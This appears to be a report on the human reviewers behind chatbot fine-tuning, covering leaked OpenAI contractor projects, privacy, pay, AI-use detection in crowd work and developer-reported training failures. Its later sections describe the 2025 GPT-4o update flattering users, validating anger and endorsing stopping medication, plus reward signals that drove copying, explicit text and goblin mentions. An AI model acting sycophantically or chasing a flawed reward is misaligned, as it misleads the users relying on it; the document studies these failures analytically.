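In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported on leaked documents from Project Lily, in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. According to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a contractor picks a task from a dashboard and does it in three steps:

1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. Summarise what the user seems to want.
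3. Rate and critique a set of replies that ChatGPT has generated.

According to one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show that contractors worked to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop it from presenting itself as a person.

None of the developers' reports described above mentions a step like the second one. Such a step could help an auditor understand why two reviewers disagree. Suppose a user writes, "Can you look at my cover letter?" One reviewer takes this as a request for proofreading and another as a request for an honest opinion. They may then rank the same replies in opposite orders, and both rankings may be sensible. Their summaries would show that they disagreed about the request rather than the replies.

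Leaked instructions are good evidence of what a company asked for, but they can't show how closely the contractors followed them or what OpenAI did with the ratings afterwards. OpenAI could have used the same ratings to train a reward model, select examples for supervised fine-tuning or measure whether a new version was better than the old one.

### Privacy

The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but some prompts appear below a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which sometimes includes where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

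OpenAI told 404 Media that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see a conversation. OpenAI's description of the model warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too much or too little when context is limited. The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but they have already read the information by then.

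Stronger filtering would protect users better but would make some replies harder to judge. A person who asks how much notice to give on a flat in Glasgow needs an answer based on Scottish law. If the filter removes the city, the reviewer can't tell whether the reply uses the right law.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that Anthropic limits this to users who have switched on the relevant setting and says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their conversations, but it pointed to a help page after the article came out.

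Removing usernames may not be enough under European law. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must inform people before it passes on their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. Constantin, a journalist, applies the ruling to OpenAI and concludes that its duty began when it collected the conversations. The case itself concerned an EU banking authority.

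Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action in the United States, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. That number is unproven but possible, since 300 contractors each reading 40 conversations a day would get through three million in 250 working days.

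Meta faced similar reports a year earlier. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that contractors who reviewed conversations with the company's chatbot said they could see phone numbers and email addresses, and that two had seen selfies. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what contractors see, but that contractors on personalisation projects may see some personal information as part of their work. Some of the exposure at Meta was therefore intentional, whereas OpenAI attributes its own to the filter's mistakes.

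### Project Stagecraft

Some of OpenAI's contractors write tasks instead of judging replies. Business Insider reported on one such project, Stagecraft, on 1 April 2026. Between 3,000 and 4,000 freelancers work on Stagecraft through the data company Handshake AI, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site that summarised the report.

A contractor invents a "job persona" based on their own experience, then writes a request as if asking a colleague to do real work. The request includes the background, the goal, any reference material and a description of what the colleague should deliver. In one example, a nurse specialist asks for a ten-page review of the medical literature on a disease. The instructions tell contractors not to adjust the level of detail to what they think "AI will need".

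Each submission reportedly goes through three reviews. Handshake AI does two, including one in which an industry expert checks the details of the job, and OpenAI does the third. The extra reviews help only if they catch errors the others miss. If each review independently caught 70% of errors, 2.7% would remain after all three, but if all three missed the same errors, 30% would remain, as many as after a single review. Using an industry expert for one review probably makes the reviews somewhat independent, but measuring how independent would require the number of errors found at each stage.

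DigitalToday describes the project as training for ChatGPT, but according to the guide, the data serve to "map economically relevant tasks and evaluate the model's capabilities", which sounds more like testing. The three-stage review is therefore evidence of how OpenAI checks contractors' work, but OpenAI may check fine-tuning data differently.

### Dismissals for using AI

A week after the Lily article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on contractors across several OpenAI projects. Some of these projects can include more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document. All three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said the rules forbid using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One said people in the projects use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared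 what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI companies. Fortune (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI had come to rely on Mercor and other newer suppliers while winding down its work with Scale AI. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

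The interviews and Mercor's statement together show that dismissals happen, but not how many reviewers use AI. In a project of 10,000 people, "tons" could mean 1% of them or 20%.

Cox also obtained a guideline for auditors, which calls the auditors "reviewers" and the people they check "evaluators". It forbids auditors to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools are unreliable. They also can't use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, even to write comments. If they suspect someone has used AI, they must not say why, since explaining would make AI use easier to hide. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, such as frequent dashes, and work that arrives very quickly.

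It makes sense to look at several clues together, because many people like dashes and experienced reviewers may be fast, but auditors can still wrongly suspect many people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and auditors correctly suspect 80% of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the others. They would then suspect 800 people who had used AI and 450 who hadn't, so 36% of the suspects would be innocent. These rates are invented, and an auditing team would need to measure its own before treating a suspicion as proof. It couldn't rely on the contractors' discussions instead. People often post examples in chat channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes, but the people answering can seldom check.

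Keeping the reasons secret also makes it harder for reviewers to improve, because auditors' comments normally teach them what to do differently. A reviewer whom an auditor wrongly accuses can't correct the auditor's mistake, or even argue against it, without knowing what looked suspicious.

The ban is consistent with developers' own heavy use of model-written data, because a developer that wants such data can choose the model, check its output and pay far less than for human work. If a contractor secretly pastes in an AI answer, the developer pays for human judgement and gets an unknown model's instead. It also loses an independent check on its own models, particularly if the contractor used one of them. Developers that supply AI help openly, as Baichuan does when it gives reviewers model-written critiques, at least know which labels it may have influenced.

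Cox links the dismissals to model collapse, in which models get worse from training on AI-generated text. That harm is plausible here, but it would depend on how much AI text gets past the auditors and what else is in the training data.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, reported either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst, and doubted that this made much difference with hundreds of other people rating too. A random choice between two completions is right half the time, so it adds noise without favouring either answer. Deliberately choosing the worse completion does more damage because it cancels out a correct label from somebody else. It isn't clear from one person's account how common either habit is.

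### How researchers measured AI use in 2023

To estimate how many workers use AI, researchers need a task for which they can recognise AI-written answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, chose a task from a 2019 experiment, before ChatGPT existed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, summarised abstracts of medical papers. The researchers ran a similar task around 1 June 2023, paying $1 for a summary of about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

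The researchers had 128 summaries from the old experiment that people had certainly written. They had ChatGPT write 320 more from the workers' instructions, then trained a small language model to tell the two kinds apart. This classifier was right 99% of the time on texts it hadn't seen in training, and 97% when the abstracts were also new. GPTZero, the detector named in OpenAI's guideline, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. A detector built for one task can work far better than a general one, but OpenAI would need many such detectors to cover its contractors' varied work.

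The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written, so the result depends on the cut-off the researchers choose. Counting every summary above 50% gave 21 of the 46, or 46%, while counting only those above 98% gave 15, or 33%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs. The small sample creates a wider range of uncertainty, with 95% intervals of 31% to 61% for the 50% cut-off and 20% to 45% for the 98% cut-off.

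The researchers also recorded what workers typed and pasted, and used this to check the classifier, which had seen only the text. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier judged all five to be human. This is weak support, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right one time in twenty. Pasting didn't prove AI use either, since many workers pasted sentences from the abstract. But 13 summaries involved pasting and had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of them, even with the stricter cut-off. The pasted text must have come from somewhere else, probably a chatbot.

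A month later, a larger team repeated the measurement on Prolific, a platform researchers use to recruit participants (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They collected summaries from 168 workers and estimated that 33–35% had used a language model, depending on how they handled the classifier's errors. The pasting records were again consistent with the classifier's results, as it flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% of the others.

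The team then tested ways to prevent it. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three ways of asking with three levels of difficulty. Some workers saw no request about AI, some saw an indirect one to use their own words, and some saw a direct request not to use language models. The abstract appeared either as normal text, as an image that workers couldn't copy from, or on a page with copying and pasting disabled. The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

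| Request | Normal text | Text as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On average across the table, the direct request lowered AI use by about six percentage points, and each obstacle lowered it by seven or eight. The indirect request lowered it by about two, which could easily be due to chance. Even under the strictest versions, an estimated 16% of workers still used AI. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that disabling paste also prevents researchers from using pasting as a clue to AI use.

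Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT was not a reliable check. Only 11 of the 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or left traces of ChatGPT's web page in their answers admitted to using it. Another 31 workers admitted to using it, although the detection methods had missed them.

The experiment also measured how AI use affected the summaries. Those that the classifier flagged kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the rest. An earlier study found that this measure closely tracks human ratings of quality. The flagged summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a similarity measure, compared with 27.1% for the rest. An auditor checking each summary for completeness would probably have preferred the AI-written ones, and would have had to read many together to notice the loss of variety.

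Preventing AI use also had a drawback. Among summaries classified as human-written, those from workers who had seen the direct request kept 6.2% fewer keywords. Perhaps these workers avoided other helpful tools too, or perhaps the other groups' summaries included good AI-written ones that the classifier had missed.

These effects were measured in the summaries themselves, not in a model trained on them. They apply most directly to rewrites and written comments, because a reviewer can paste the instructions into a chatbot and paste back the result. A reviewer who asks a chatbot which of two completions is better submits only a click, so this kind of classifier has no text to examine.

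The figures also date from the summer of 2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to become outdated quickly. New tools that could read images or work without copying and pasting were already appearing. Cox's interviews from 2026 suggest that the practice has continued among contractors hired for their expertise, despite explicit bans and dismissals.

### Pay and job security

The terms of the job may explain why workers hurry, cheat or leave. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and hour-long interviews with 15 of them. The union announced that the results documented "precarious working conditions" (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

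The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on large social media sites and through worker networks between April and July 2025. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their jobs included training and evaluating language models, rating search results and checking content for safety, so not every answer concerns fine-tuning.

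People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and no one knows how many saw it and ignored it. The percentages therefore describe only these 160 people. They show that the conditions exist at several vendors, but not how common they are in the industry. The text is also inconsistent, giving the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, and describing 31% as "nearly a quarter".

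The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. 66% of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 and waits eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour. 53% said they weren't paid for taking tests to qualify for work.

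Specialists can earn much more. One Stagecraft contractor said freelancers on the project receive at least $50 an hour. But specialists don't always get specialist work. One survey respondent with a PhD described doing the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Some people take these jobs because work in their own field is scarce. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who looked for an entry-level media job for four to five months before joining xAI. Khan spent six months correcting transcripts for the company's chatbot, Grok, and doing other tasks, and called the job "being an editor of a robot".

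The work can also stop without warning. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, lost access for three months over an unspecified rule violation, until a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated flag had caused the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that platforms withhold the reasons for suspensions to avoid helping scammers. OpenAI's guideline gives auditors a similar reason for not disclosing suspected AI use.

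Low pay and insecurity plausibly reduce the quality of the labels. People who expect to lose their access have less reason to learn a long set of instructions, and a vendor that suspends good reviewers by mistake loses their experience. But the survey didn't examine any labels, so it can't show whether better-paid or more secure workers produce better ones. Formal models of reviewers' incentives make predictions about this, but testing them would require data on the work itself.

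### Time limits, unclear standards and training

In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said this was often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker received nothing for it. On another, workers had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if they didn't succeed. A Telus worker said anyone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task was paid for five.

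Such estimates cause the most trouble when tasks vary in length, as they did at Airbnb. A time limit near the median there would have been far too short for the longest tasks.

Hurried reviewers might judge a long answer by its opening, skip checking its facts, or avoid long tasks altogether. More than 60% of respondents said they skip or escalate tasks at least occasionally because there isn't enough time, and 33% do so frequently every week. If nobody picks these tasks up later, the dataset will contain too few long and difficult prompts. Meta's experience with the filter that removed hard coding examples makes this harm plausible, but the survey didn't track what happened to the skipped tasks.

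The workers who had to provoke failures faced a different temptation. A reviewer nearing the end of two unpaid hours has a reason to report a doubtful failure as real, so an auditor would need to check these reports with particular care.

Respondents were often unsure how vendors judged their work. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker on several platforms said rejected tasks often came back without an explanation. Another, a business specialist, said someone without that background had marked down their answer. This worker could appeal, but managers suggested instead doing more tasks to raise the average.

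If that account is accurate, the vendor may have kept a wrong correction in its data and a misleading score for the worker. But this is only the worker's side, and an auditor without a business background can still be right about a clear factual error or a broken instruction.

The survey's headline figure is that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. This appears to include everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. It happened several times a day to 20% and several times a week to another 26%, while 37% said it happened at least once a month. Just under half therefore had the problem every week, which is still a lot for work that depends on following detailed rules.

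A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that the company expected raters to be 97% accurate using documents that didn't cover many of the responses they had to rate. An AI fact-checker in Florida described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Lambert's account of the first weeks of a contract, from the buyer's side, agrees with the complaint about poor instructions.

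Developers sometimes ask reviewers to judge responses they don't fully understand. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage Gemini raters to pass specialised responses to someone with the right knowledge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about drug doses is well organised and responds to the question. But if the developer records only an overall preference, the rater could choose a clear answer with a dangerous dose over a clumsy one with the right dose. Whether this happened depends on how Google used the ratings, which the policy change doesn't show.

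Vendors could measure how much these conditions matter by giving the same items to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, one with five minutes per item and the other with fifteen, and comparing their results on gold items. They could test clearer instructions or extra training the same way. The Telus worker in the survey said that the company already scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, so some vendors have most of what they need to run such an experiment.

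## Two training failures reported by the developers themselves

Reviewers know what they were asked to do but rarely find out what the model learned from their work, while developers can see both. Two OpenAI accounts, one of a 2019 experiment and the other of a 2025 ChatGPT update, give enough detail to trace how human judgements affected a model's behaviour and where things went wrong.

### Summaries that copied their source

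The 2019 failure happened in the summarisation experiment in which Ziegler and colleagues compared online with offline collection. GPT-2 read up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or news article and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. Reviewers from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. Under their instructions, a good summary was useful, made sense on its own and accurately stated the important points. A summary was bad if it contained information that wasn't in the text. The instructions didn't cover copying.

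After online training with 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Reviewers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

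According to figures in OpenAI's 2019 blog post about the experiment, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, GPT-2 had copied only about 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 8% on news before this training. That was enough for reviewers to see copies fairly often. If every summary had been a single sentence and the four in each set had been independent, 14% of the Reddit sets and 29% of the news sets would have included a copy. Each time a reviewer picked a copy, the reward model learned to score copying a little higher. The language model then copied more, and it produced the next summaries that reviewers saw.

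Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the reviewers' choices. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each source, counting a summary as accurate if the text supported everything in it:

| Training | Sentences copied (Reddit, news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit, news) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original GPT-2 | 4%, 8% | 6, 6 |
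| Supervised, on human summaries | 3%, 16% | 8, 19 |
| Supervised, then reviewers' choices | 6%, 30% | 11, 20 |
| Reviewers' choices only | 71%, 98% | 26, 29 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined facts wrongly, while a sentence copied from an article is usually accurate. If accuracy explains the result, the reviewers followed their instructions, and OpenAI got a model whose output was dull but mostly accurate.

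The researchers found that the human summaries were also accurate and conveyed the overall message better, so accuracy doesn't explain why reviewers preferred the copies. The researchers therefore suspected that reviewers were using a quick check. Seeing whether a sentence appears in the source takes much less time than working out whether a summary captures the point. The blog post describes the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". This remains an inference from the pattern of choices, without timings or interviews to support it.

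Length may also have mattered. Reviewers saw only model summaries that ended between the 55th and 75th token, while human summaries could be shorter. In one randomly chosen example, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the human summary has 27 words and the model's has 50. The model's summary also includes how long the plane had been there, so a careful reviewer could reasonably have preferred it. To test whether reviewers relied on the quick check, researchers could ask them to choose between an unimportant sentence copied from the source and an accurate paraphrase of the main point of the same length.

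The model showed some skill in choosing what to copy. It began with the source's first three words on 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles, but almost never when the text opened with something uninformative such as "hi". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the fine-tuned model may have learned nothing from the reviewers about which sentences matter.

### How poor labels got through

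Scale AI tested its freelance reviewers. A small group of trusted reviewers labelled summaries from the original GPT-2, and Scale kept the summaries on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the freelancers' work, used them to estimate how reliable each freelancer was, and removed those who did badly.

Online collection left little time to check labelers, so poor labels could reach the reward model before Scale had identified the labelers responsible. Labels typically came back within about 30 minutes, but judging a labeler requires answers to several gold items. The team refitted the reward model from scratch at every update, so it could in principle have left out bad labels later, but the language model would have kept the behavior it had already learned from them.

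The gold items also became less useful as training went on, because they came from the original GPT-2 and looked increasingly different from the real tasks. An attentive freelancer could have learned to recognise them. Freelancers who relied on the quick check might have passed anyway. Only 6 of 30 summaries from the original model were accurate, so when one of the four summaries was a copy, it was probably often the right answer. Scale's test could catch people who clicked at random, but it was poorly suited to catching people who always chose the copy.

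Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality limited their results and that online collection had made it worse. Comparing the online and offline models can't confirm this, because Scale worked to the same fast turnaround for both. The researchers' own judgements also often differed from the reviewers'. For a follow-up in 2020, OpenAI hired a few contractors to work on summaries more carefully. Collecting in batches would have given someone a chance to notice that reviewers kept choosing copies. But an auditor who checked each label against the instructions might still have accepted those choices, since the instructions didn't count copying as a fault.

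### A reward with the wrong sign

The same team had a stranger failure while training GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful tone. The team told reviewers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. A programming error then reversed the sign of the reward.

Training was supposed to maximise the reward model's score minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, or $r - \beta d$ for short. Reversing the whole expression gives $-r + \beta d$, which rewards drift and would normally produce gibberish. But the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, and for that term the two reversals cancelled. The model was left maximising

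$$-r - \beta d,$$

so it looked for the text with the lowest scores while keeping its English natural. Explicit text had the lowest scores. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

The reviewers' labels were correct, but more of them would have made the problem worse. Each new label that ranked explicit text last would have trained the reward model to score it even lower, and because the reward was reversed, the language model would have become more likely to write it. The reviewers also had no way to stop the run.

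Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any reviewer stop training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop an assembly line. This makes most sense with online collection, where reviewers read the current model's output and may notice a problem hours before the researchers do. An automatic alarm could also have worked. In its online runs, the team regularly asked reviewers to choose among two completions from the original model and two from the current one. With the reward reversed, the share of choices going to the current model would have fallen towards zero, and the software could have paused training.

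### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, such as ChatGPT endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication.

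OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them, and unlike hired reviewers, they have no instructions to follow and nobody checks their ratings.

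OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back. An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the user signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply moves ahead once the user signal's weight passes about 43%, even though both replies' scores on each signal stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

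It is uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account is more cautious. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI initially assessed that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

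Some of the behaviour may not have come from training. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. OpenAI changed this message as a first repair late on Sunday 27 April, before it fully withdrew the update.

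### Why the testers' doubts didn't stop the release

Before releasing an update, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, ran safety tests, and ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

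OpenAI says that in the vibe check, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning about the version, which staff called HH. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal test reports, but they give different impressions of how clearly the testers had named the problem.

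Good results on the fixed prompts and in the A/B test favored releasing the update. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

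The A/B test was weak evidence against the testers' doubts. OpenAI had just trained the model to produce replies that users liked, and the test measured whether users liked its replies, so a model that had learned to flatter would pass. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about the same problem in 2019, when Scale's reviewers both trained and evaluated their models. A good result in such a test shows only that the model has learned what the judges reward, which may not be the right thing. The staff doing the vibe check judged the model against the Model Spec instead, so their doubts contained information that the A/B test couldn't provide.

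### What OpenAI changed

The withdrawal returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, known internally as GG, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT annoyingly flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

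In its longer account, OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, it had promised to change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

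In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for an independent check of them. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. In early tests on live traffic, it found sycophancy 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users than with GPT-4o. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy, which it had failed to do in April. But it isn't clear from these figures whether OpenAI would now delay a release that users liked because a tester was uneasy about it. Usage also remained a priority. In October 2025, a memo to staff set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

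### Three faults with different remedies

| Failure | What people judged | What went wrong | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied summaries | Reviewers preferred copies | The labels rewarded something the researchers didn't want | Researchers reading a batch of labels before training |
| Reversed reward | Reviewers put explicit text last | The code turned low scores into high rewards | A stop button for reviewers, or an automatic alarm |
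| GPT-4o update | Users liked agreeable replies; expert testers had doubts | The user signal favoured flattery, and the doubts didn't block the release | A test for sycophancy, or testers with power to delay the release |

More labels of the same kind would not have fixed any of these failures. More reviewers using the quick check would have made the preference for copies look more certain. More correct labels would have strengthened the reversed reward, and a larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked flattery. The useful remedies add something the labels lack, such as a comparison with the researchers' own judgement or a way for someone to interrupt the process.

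The 2019 experiment is better documented than the GPT-4o case. For the experiment, outsiders can read sample summaries, the reviewers' instructions, some of the labels and the results of several training runs. For GPT-4o, they have OpenAI's explanation and reporters' interviews, but no comparison between a model trained with the thumbs signal and one trained without it. Both cases come from one company that chose to publish them. They show that these failures can happen to an experienced team, but not how often they happen or how many go unreported.

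The GPT-4o case also doesn't show that human preferences cause sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three openly documented models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, which is about why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the last, but they suggest that removing the thumbs signal would have left much of the tendency in place.

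OpenAI has since reported another reward that encouraged unintended behavior. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often, which the company traced to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that the behavior spread to other modes during training. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

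More evidence about GPT-4o may come from the courts or regulators. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could include the reward weights, the A/B test results and the testers' written comments.

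## How quality is controlled and how often reviewers agree

The gold items in OpenAI's 2019 experiment could catch people who clicked at random, but they probably missed people who always chose the copied summary. Every control has similar gaps, so careful projects combine several.

| Control | What the project does | Fault it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Tests candidates before they start | Missing knowledge or misread instructions | Can't detect carelessness that starts later |
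| Gold items | Hides items with known answers in the real work | Carelessness during the work | Covers only mistakes that the gold items test for |
| Shared items | Gives some items to several reviewers | A reviewer whose standard differs from the others' | Can't detect a mistake that everyone makes |
| Several reviewers per task | Combines their answers | One person's slip | Confirms a mistake that most of them make |
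| Removal of outliers | Drops the answers or people furthest from the rest | Wrong clicks and careless work | May drop the only person who noticed a real error |
| Adjudication | Has a senior person settle disagreements | Errors on which reviewers differ | Skips errors on which they agree |
| Spot checks | Has an auditor recheck a random sample | Batches with many errors | Misses most rare errors |
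| Required reasons | Makes reviewers explain their choices | Choices that rest on a mistake | Takes time, and a chatbot can write the reason |
| Drift check | Repeats the same comparison over months | A gradual change in standards | Can't detect a standard that was wrong from the start |

### The controls in use

For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, candidates took a ten-item test in their subject, and 24 of 33 crowd workers passed. A test this short can only roughly separate strong candidates from weak ones. With yes/no answers and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses would pass about 5% of the time, and someone who answers 70% of items correctly would pass 38% of the time. A project therefore has to keep checking people's work after they pass.

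For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 people labelled the sentiment of comments on a political crisis in Bangladesh. All of them had passed an entry test, but the team also checked their work using gold items, which have known correct labels and made up 2% of the total. Anyone who fell below the required standard had to stop, practise on ambiguous cases and qualify again, and the team rechecked the affected batches. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a harsher rule for a dataset of 64,390 video pairs. Its team made 5% of the pairs hidden tests and discarded all the work of anyone who failed them. This keeps out work by people who never tried, but it also discards the good work that others did before they got tired.

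Gold items need a mix of right answers. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) included ten gold items in each set of 50, all marked by earlier screening as very likely inappropriate. Native speakers had to judge more than 95% of these inappropriate, so someone who marked every text inappropriate would have passed. Two people also judged each text and a third settled their differences, which would probably have exposed such a person.

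Gold items also cost money, because workers are paid for answers that aren't used in training. Ziegler and colleagues noted that for a short training run, the answers used to find good workers can easily outnumber the labels needed for training.

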